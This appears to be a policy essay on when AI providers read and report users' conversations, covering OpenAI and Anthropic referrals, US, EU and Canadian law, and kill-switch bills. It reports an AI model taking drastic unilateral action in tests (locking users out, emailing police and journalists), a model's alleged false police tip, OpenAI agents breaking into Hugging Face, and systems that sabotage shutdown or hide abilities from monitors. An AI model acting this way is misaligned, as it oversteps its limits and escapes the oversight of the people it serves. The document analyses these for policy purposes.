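In another OpenAI case, a teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing an attack on his school with ChatGPT. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, OpenAI's leaders decided not to refer him either, but employees know of no violence by him since. On the published facts, the evidence against him looks stronger than that in the Tumbler Ridge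 account. It would be odd to call the Texas decision right and the Tumbler Ridge decision wrong just because of what happened afterwards.

### OpenAI's lower threshold

The Texas case was among about ten that OpenAI staff discussed at a meeting in the summer of 2025. Investigators wanted to report far more users than the roughly 15 to 30 a year the company typically referred. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company worried that police arriving unannounced would distress a young person and their family. That worry is partly justified when most flags are wrong, because OpenAI can reverse a mistaken ban on appeal but can't undo a police visit.

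In her letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals. A conversation may now justify a referral even if the user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, local sources of help for users in distress, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

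OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement seem to have risen steeply. The company announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 25 to 50 times the earlier figure. The comparison is uncertain, because the earlier figure comes from unnamed people and the later one from the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown. The total could include threats against a former partner as well as plans for a massacre.

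Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week, far below the 655 that the invented system would report. OpenAI may be looking for something rarer, applying a stricter standard or missing more people. Outsiders can't tell which, and they don't know how many of the 200 users were dangerous. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). They would be much more useful if they included the number of accounts reviewed and what the police found, since the number of referrals rises whether the company gets better at recognising danger or just becomes more cautious.

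OpenAI is also adding measures that do less harm when a suspicion is wrong. If a user's recent conversations contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could help an attacker. OpenAI plans to let it end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı* reports that OpenAI's alerts to parents, which at first covered signs of self-harm, now also cover violations of its rules on violence. A provider can reasonably take these steps on evidence too weak for a police referral. A parent may also know whether the child is writing a story or has access to a gun.

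### Users whom Anthropic reported

The police became aware of several users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in the second half of 2026. On Friday 14 August, a man in San Francisco wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The company banned him and told the police the following Tuesday. He told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

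On 26 September a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a human team at Anthropic read them, and the company contacted the authorities. For *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, Tom's Hardware checked the court records, which list a felony charge dated 30 September under Florida's law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The arrest report was not yet in the court file, so the details of the conversation come from press accounts of that report. The woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. According to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, she denied that she meant to attack anyone. A court has not yet decided whether she is guilty.

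The third case began on 24 November, when a man in South Korea, annoyed with Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and to send explosives as cargo. Anthropic told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police searched his flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, and found no explosives. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that the officers saw no danger and ended the investigation at the scene. They had not formally booked him and were still considering whether a threat typed to a chatbot could be a crime.

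A company that receives a bomb threat has good reason to report it even if most people who make such threats are only angry, so the Korean report shouldn't simply be counted as a false alarm. The Florida report isn't clearly a success either, because the charge concerns the woman's threat, and a conviction wouldn't prove that she would have attacked. The same is true of a Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI after he spoke to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. His plea does confirm that OpenAI was right about the threat.

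In all three of Anthropic's cases, the user named a target and explicitly threatened it. Those users are much easier to recognise than a fraudster who asks for a polite email or a person who plans an attack without mentioning it. In two of the cases, the target was Anthropic, so the company had to judge a threat against its own staff. That gives it a strong reason to be cautious on their behalf and less reason to weigh the user's privacy.

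The delays are also a concern. Four days passed before the San Francisco police heard from Anthropic, and eight passed between the Korean man's message and the search, although Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI at once. Neither response would have stopped somebody who meant to act the next morning. The police also don't always receive all the evidence. Common Dreams, a news site, reports that Anthropic gave the San Francisco police no transcripts, so officers couldn't judge for themselves how serious the threat was. Sending only a summary protects some of the user's privacy, but the police then have to trust the company's judgement about whether the user might have been joking.

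### What providers publish

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows it to disclose a user's data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. That wording covers all three reports, but also many threats that Anthropic presumably ignores. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises the company's policies for describing what it may do but not who decides, how quickly, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall short of it. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*, Anthropic has not explained why it referred the Korean man in particular.

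A provider has some reason to keep its exact criteria private, because people could learn to stay just short of meeting them. But this doesn't justify secrecy about totals, response times or error rates, which are of little use to an attacker.

The regular transparency reports cover a different activity, government requests for data. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, and leaves out cases the company referred on its own initiative. OpenAI reported receiving 10 emergency requests in that half-year and disclosing data in response to one of them. In the first half of 2026 it received 28. Between the two half-years, requests for the content of conversations rose from 75 to 146, and requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. These numbers give some idea of how often the police already suspect a user, but are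 of very little use for judging how well a provider recognises a misuser whom nobody else suspects.

### When the model makes the report

An AI system can contact the police only if it has a tool for doing so, such as email. Anthropic described such a case in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 document about the model's tests and risks. Testers gave the model control of a computer, told it to act boldly and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic presented this as a risk and advised customers to be careful with instructions that encourage a model to take the initiative.

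Letting an agent report misuse has some merit, because an agent that works through a company's accounts may find a fraud that no outsider would see, and the manager in charge may be the culprit. The kind of law-following agent O'Keefe and colleagues propose would refuse to help him, but it wouldn't have to tell anyone. *Whistle-Blowing Models* predicts that once people know models can report their users, the police and legislators will insist that they do.

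But the wrongdoing in Anthropic's tests was staged, so every email to the authorities would have been a false report. An agent often sees only some of the relevant facts. It may find a backdated invoice without knowing that the company's lawyers are already aware of it. The base-rate problem applies here too, and it is worse if a report goes straight to the police, because no reviewer removes the mistakes first. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so one misunderstanding of an ordinary accounting practice could produce thousands of accusations in a week.

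One such error may already have reached a police force. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) claims that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide during an automated test in July 2026, and that the company told the police about it 81 days later. The site cites only its own earlier reporting, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

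In the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right. For now, though, it asks Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude can still object or decline to continue, and Anthropic's staff can refer a user whom its monitoring has flagged. No such staff monitor an agent run from downloaded weights, so the agent might be the only witness to its operator's misconduct, and the operator could retrain it not to report.

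## When an overseer may read and report what users do

Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI broke no Canadian law when it did not report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, and that it would have broken no American law if the user had lived in the United States. In both countries, the law mostly allows providers to report dangerous users but does not require it. Many people now want a legal duty to report. In the United States, the wording of that duty would matter a great deal, because requiring providers to search users' conversations could make the evidence they find unusable in court.

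### Private searches and government searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so officials usually need a warrant to read someone's private papers. It binds the government but not private companies. If a provider scans its customers' messages on its own initiative and finds evidence of a crime, prosecutors can generally use what it passes on. But if the government orders or strongly encourages the scan, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, decide that the search needed a warrant, and exclude the evidence from the trial.

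The 2016 federal appeals court decision in *United States v. Ackerman* depended on who had opened an email. AOL, an email provider, used software that compared attachments with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. One of four pictures attached to Walter Ackerman's email matched. AOL blocked the email and, without anyone there opening it, forwarded it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and looked at all four pictures without a warrant.

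The court held that NCMEC was a government body, or at least acted as the government's agent, and that it had searched further than AOL had. AOL's software had revealed only that one picture matched a known image, so the email and the other three attachments could have contained anything. Ackerman's conviction survived because the courts later found that the investigators had acted in good faith, but prosecutors can't always count on such a finding.

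AOL made its report under section 2258A of title 18 of the federal code, which requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. Van Dort gives the maximum fine as $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones, and fines rise for repeated failures. Yet Congress stated in the same section that providers don't have to look for the material. De Mello Barreto (2025) explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that defendants have argued that the reporting duty turns providers into government agents. Appeals courts have rejected this argument because companies remain free not to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

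If Congress removed that clause and ordered chatbot providers to scan every conversation for planned violence, a defendant caught by the scan could argue that the government had searched his conversations without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. If he won, the scanning requirement would have undermined the prosecution it was meant to make possible. He might lose, because in 1989 the Supreme Court upheld drug tests of railway workers under federal safety rules, even though it treated the railways' tests as government searches. But those tests protected passengers in a closely regulated industry, and a court would have to extend that ruling considerably to allow scanning the private conversations of millions of people for use in criminal trials.

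The problem in Ackerman is harder with chatbot conversations than with pictures. A fingerprint match makes it almost certain what a picture shows, yet appeals courts have disagreed about whether the police may open a matching file that nobody at the company has viewed. A classifier's score for "violent intent" is much weaker evidence of what a conversation contains. A provider that wants its referral to hold up in court therefore has good reason to have its staff read passages before sending them.

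### What users can expect to keep private

The police can also ask the provider for a user's conversations. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If the doctrine applied fully to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment wouldn't stop the police from obtaining conversations without a warrant, though a statute still might.

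Courts have since narrowed the doctrine for digital records. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court gave emails stored with a provider more protection than ordinary business records. The police in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his mobile phone company. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and normally required a warrant, even though the company owned the records.

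De Mello Barreto applies three considerations from *Carpenter* to AI. The first is how revealing the information is. Chatbot users have a strong case for protection here, because a conversation may describe a person's private life outright, while a list of places only hints at it. The second is how much information there is and how many people it covers, which also favours protection as more people use chatbots. The third is whether the collection is automatic and hard to avoid. The case for protection is weaker here because people choose to type each question, but it will get stronger as companies build AI into ordinary office software.

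Email is probably the closest comparison, but an email provider carries a message to somebody else, while a chatbot provider receives the message and produces the reply. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the chatbot provider is a party to the conversation and free to disclose it. But few users think they are confiding in a company's employees, and usually no employee reads the exchange. It is unsettled which view courts will accept.

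### The emergency exception

The Fourth Amendment does not stop a provider from independently deciding to report a user to the police, even if the user has full constitutional protection. The main federal limit on such disclosures is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to the government. Van Dort describes the Act's emergency exception, which lets a provider disclose a conversation if it believes in good faith that someone's life or physical safety is in serious danger and that the authorities need the information immediately.

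The exception for danger to life plainly covers a user who writes that he has bought a rifle and will shoot a named colleague tomorrow. It is much less clear whether it covers somebody who has written violent scenes for weeks without mentioning a target, although the provider needs only an honest belief that a life is in danger and doesn't have to be right. It doesn't cover a fraudster who wants a convincing email, because nobody's life is in danger. To report him, the provider would need another exception, such as his consent. Companies usually claim to have obtained consent through their privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether this is enough.

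The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. Van Dort found nothing in the Act or elsewhere in American law that obliges providers to report credible threats of violence. OpenAI's former requirement of "credible and imminent planning" was therefore its own policy. The exception implies urgency but doesn't require the provider to identify a plan.

The Act may not cover chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for services that store or process data for customers. A chatbot might count as a processing service, but part of the Act protects data only if the provider may not use it for other purposes, and many AI companies reserve the right to train models on conversations. If the Act doesn't apply, a provider has more freedom to report users, but also to disclose their conversations for worse reasons.

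### Therapists and banks as models

The best-known American duty to warn comes from a murder case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most states now have some version of this duty.

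Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, considers whether the same reasoning should apply to AI companies. They too may learn of a threat that nobody else knows about, and they can pass on a warning with little effort. Therapists owe their patients strict confidentiality, which makes warnings legally awkward, while American AI companies have weaker obligations. Those weaker obligations would make it easier for the companies to comply, but they don't make the conversations any less private to the people who had them.

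The analogy is also weak because the California court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient to make an exception. American law doesn't normally make people liable for failing to stop somebody else's crime. A therapist has training, meets the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a provider may know a user only through an email address and some text that could be fiction. British Columbia's lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge, filed in California on 21 September 2026, may test how far a company's duty extends. Bruno (2026) cautions in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that the lawsuit's claims are unproven.

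Bank reporting is a model that depends less on personal relationships. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts, and later rules added reports of suspicious activity. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to De Mello Barreto, it did so because the records covered specific kinds of transaction, had a clear connection to law enforcement, and were available to the government only through legal process. Giansante makes the same comparison in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* to argue that no industry which can endanger the public should set its own threshold for reporting.

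Banks can monitor customers on the government's orders partly because the Supreme Court gives bank records little protection. If courts decide that chatbot conversations deserve as much protection as email, requiring AI providers to monitor users in the same way could be unconstitutional. De Mello Barreto suggests limits that might make such a scheme constitutional. Software would look only for signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. Providers would not send unflagged conversations to the government, would delete their records after a fixed time, and could face lawsuits from users whose data they mishandled. The police could not use the material to pursue lesser crimes. These limits would make the scheme easier to defend, but it would miss nearly all fraud and most ordinary violence.

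### What a duty to report would do

Van Dort proposes that providers send conversations flagged by their software to a tipline, where experts would decide which ones the police should see. This would take hard decisions away from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. But with the hypothetical detector from the discussion of error rates, the tipline would receive over a million reports a week, nearly all about harmless people. If the government ran the tipline, or controlled it as closely as it does NCMEC, the experts might also need a warrant to read conversations that nobody at the company had read.

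Lior proposes a narrower duty, which would arise only after software had flagged a user and a human had reviewed the case. It could be limited at first to the most serious and credible threats. This avoids the large number of false alarms and fits well with *Ackerman*, but it gives companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, since the duty would not arise if nobody reviewed the flag. In one lawsuit that Lior describes, a father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it before the son took his own life. On those alleged facts, the duty would apply only if somebody at Google had reviewed the flags.

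A company might also stop looking for misuse. De Mello Barreto raises this problem for any law that requires companies to report misuse but not to search for it. Requiring searches, however, raises the constitutional problem. Legislators could reduce the incentive to stop looking by making providers publish how they monitor, or by protecting a company from liability if it reviewed a case carefully but reached the wrong conclusion.

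Fear of liability could also lead companies that keep monitoring users to report too much. A provider can expect lawsuits and terrible publicity if it fails to report a future killer, but will probably lose only one customer if it reports an innocent novelist. Banks face a similar imbalance. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could follow up individually. Needless reports of planned violence can do more harm than needless bank reports, which usually sit in a database, because they may bring armed officers to someone's home.

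People who want help may also stop asking for it. A man who has frightening thoughts about hurting his family, but no wish to act on them, may tell a chatbot because he can't bear to tell a person. If he expects the police to read it, he may tell nobody. Some evidence suggests that this matters for therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duties to warn, and in 2014 reported in the *Journal of Law and Economics* that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. This is one statistical study of a crime with many causes, and chatbots are not therapists, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

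Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, objects to a reporting duty because he thinks the same logic would also apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, so companies would end up monitoring almost everything people write. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require companies to publish those processes.

A narrow duty to report would probably change little in the cases that have made people want one. Anthropic reported the users who made explicit threats against named targets even though no such law required it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible and imminent plan, and Van Dort concedes that a mandatory reporting law might not settle cases like it. To reach such cases, the law would have to require reports on weaker evidence, which would increase false alarms and the loss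 of trust. The stronger argument for a narrow duty is that it would bind companies less careful than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Europe's rules on personal data

American law restricts searches mainly when the government takes part in them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to a company's own monitoring. Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, including scanning a conversation for threats, and must limit what data it collects and how long it keeps that data.

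A provider will often rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's rights. The GDPR's preamble recognises a company's legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities in individual cases. That supports a specific referral much better than a system that scores every user's mood. Reviewing conversations about depression or suicide is even harder to justify, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. A company may use such data without consent to save a life, but only if the person is unable to consent. A provider would have a stronger legal basis if a statute authorised the review.

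Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Article 8 forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, so the EU, like the American courts, separates reporting from searching, though for different reasons. Van Dort cites article 18 as a precedent for an American law. Article 18 covers a private conversation with a chatbot only if the provider "hosts" that conversation in the legal sense, which is open to argument.

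### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Under Canadian privacy law, companies "may" disclose personal information to the authorities if they believe there is a risk of significant harm or that the law is about to be broken, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. A company that relies on the emergency provision must also tell the user in writing without delay, which could alert the user to a planned police visit.

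The main proposal for change is Bill C-34, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act*, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. The same would apply to suicide and self-harm. Providers would also have to give a new Digital Safety Commission a safety plan that includes their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, as well as how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. A company could apparently comply by stating that it had no criteria. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) gives the maximum administrative penalty as the greater of 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue.

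The bill's provisions on chatbots contain no duty to report threats to the police. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the police, and services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. This is close to what Geist recommended, and it would give the public some of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have left out. However, the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will read the disclosure rule as encouragement to report, and that the police will receive conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This worry is fair because a regulator can influence companies by publishing guidelines and counting notifications, even if it orders nothing.

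| Law | Must a provider search for threats? | May it report a danger to life? | Must it report one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes, in an emergency | No |
| European Union | No general duty | Yes, with a legal basis | Yes, if it hosts the content and suspects a crime |
| Canada, present law | No | Yes | No |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | No general duty | Yes | No, but it must disclose its criteria, if any |

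The table leaves out child sexual abuse material, which providers in the United States and Canada must report.

In early December 2026 the bill was still before a committee of the House of Commons. Pollak reports in *Ottawa’s online bill would regulate U.S. platforms* that the minister responsible said on 1 December that he would consider "reasonable" changes. Much of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Even if the bill passes soon, the commission may not be ready for 12 to 18 months or more. That is the government's own estimate, according to an opposition member quoted by Geist (2026) in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

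British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

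### Conversations the provider cannot read

All these rules depend on the provider being able to read the conversation. If it deletes each exchange as soon as the model has answered, its staff cannot review the exchange later and the police cannot obtain it with a warrant. A law modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act could require providers to keep records, but this would create a large store of private conversations that thieves could steal.

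Encryption can prevent an overseer from reading even a live conversation. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports child abuse images it finds on public Facebook pages but can't detect them on WhatsApp, where messages are encrypted by default. Chatbot conversations are harder to encrypt this way because the model has to process the user's words. Homomorphic encryption could make it possible by letting a computer calculate with data it can't read. In a simplified example, a customer wants a server to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. She adds 40 to the first and 17 to the second, then sends 43 and 22. The server returns 65, and she subtracts the 57 she added to get 8. A language model needs billions of more complicated operations on each piece of text, so homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for ordinary use with large models.

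People can already keep their conversations from any provider by running a downloaded model on their own computers. A strict reporting duty on hosted services would give people with something to hide, and many who only want privacy, another reason to switch to such models.

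## What governments can require designers to build in

Governments can order designers to keep the power to stop a system, as well as decide what providers may or must report. In 2026, American legislators proposed such a duty for the largest hosted models, and the European Commission gained authority to restrict a model's sale. These powers work well for models that run on servers a company controls, but have little effect on models whose weights anyone can download.

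### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

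- It operates an AI system whose training took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that includes such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* quotes a partner at the law firm Reed Smith who expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold. A company that only publishes weights would not be covered, because it doesn't host the model. This could change, since the department would have to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. In doing so, it would have to consider, among other factors, how developers make their weights available.

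A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Large providers can already do most of this. For example, OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic routinely bans accounts. For these companies, the bill would mainly make it more certain that they keep these abilities.

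The clause on suspending accounts comes closest to addressing ordinary misuse. It requires the company to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, or of "a violation of law or the terms of service". This would cover the email fraudster, but also a customer who might break a minor company rule, and the bill doesn't specify how likely the violation has to be. The clause doesn't require the company to suspend these accounts. The bill doesn't expressly let the Secretary order a suspension except in an emergency, so it is unclear what would happen if the company disagreed with the Secretary about an account.

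Emergency orders depend on a "covered incident", which the definition mostly limits to systems that escape control, such as by sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding their abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that their developer or operator didn't intend. The definition also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the model may be doing what its operator intends. The department could argue that the developer didn't intend the attack, but it might have to wait until the attack had caused that many deaths or that much damage.

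After an incident, the procedure would be as follows:

1. After consulting the Commerce Department and the head of national intelligence, the Secretary finds that there has been a covered incident and orders a proportionate response, which may be a full shutdown.
2. The company obeys as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and operating records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied. Officials then check, by an audit or inspection if necessary.
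3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
4. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

A company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer from the official who had shut it down. Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, so the department would need other sources to act quickly.

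Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either fine could exceed that. For a company that earns $40 billion a year, the larger fine would be less than a fifth of a day's revenue.

Lieu's office claimed in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind two recent incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But a covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began during a test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The department could reply that the test was no longer controlled once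 the agents reached another company's computers. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the bill's definition fits the break-in poorly.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. A Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. In September Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it quickly, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions (News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic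 risk", without waiting for an incident (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before they began training a very expensive model, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training, as well as the model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it would not have covered copies outside a developer's control.

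Under SB 1047, a company that published a model's weights and also ran the model as a paid service would have needed to be able to stop its own service, but not a modified version that a stranger had trained from the downloaded weights. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such qualification. It requires a covered company to be able to "shut down such technology". If that includes every copy, no covered company could lawfully publish the weights of its main model. If it includes only the company's own servers, publication remains legal, but a shutdown wouldn't affect downloaded copies. The department would have to choose between these readings when it wrote the rules.

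SB 1047 was meant to address the risk of uncontrolled copies before a model was released. It would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to explain how their tests accounted for later changes to the model.

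Under the bill, until 2027, a modified copy would have counted as a new model, with its own responsible developer, only if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards can cost tens of dollars, far below that threshold, so the original developer would have had to consider that risk before publishing the model. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This is close to comparing how hard it is to restore an ability with how hard it is to find it in another source.

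Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, though he didn't object to its shutdown clause (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of use, although smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to the same criticism because it also uses a $100 million threshold. As Toner observed, the cost of reproducing a given ability falls quickly, so a model with today's most worrying abilities may soon be too cheap to qualify. Annual revisions could lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more small companies.

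### The June 2026 export order

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a hosted model without a law requiring a kill switch. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers that evening, while its other models remained available.

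The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

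The order took effect within hours because Anthropic hosted the models; it couldn't have done so for downloaded copies. Hosting also allowed one letter to disrupt more than two weeks of work for people the government had no reason to suspect. Security vendors quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* expect similar disruption from any shutdown, particularly at small companies that depend on a single model. Providers could limit the damage by verifying users' nationality in advance, but users would then have to give up more personal data. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need such controls.

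Lieu's office cites this as the second incident that the AI Kill Switch Act would address, and complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". But finding a way around a safeguard isn't obviously a covered incident, since nobody had died and the model hadn't resisted its developer. Unless Congress widened the definition, the department would probably have to use export law again. The bill's advantage is its procedure, which would require an official finding and a report to Congress, and would give the company a right of appeal. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

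### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Under article 93, the Commission can request that a provider fix a breach of its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

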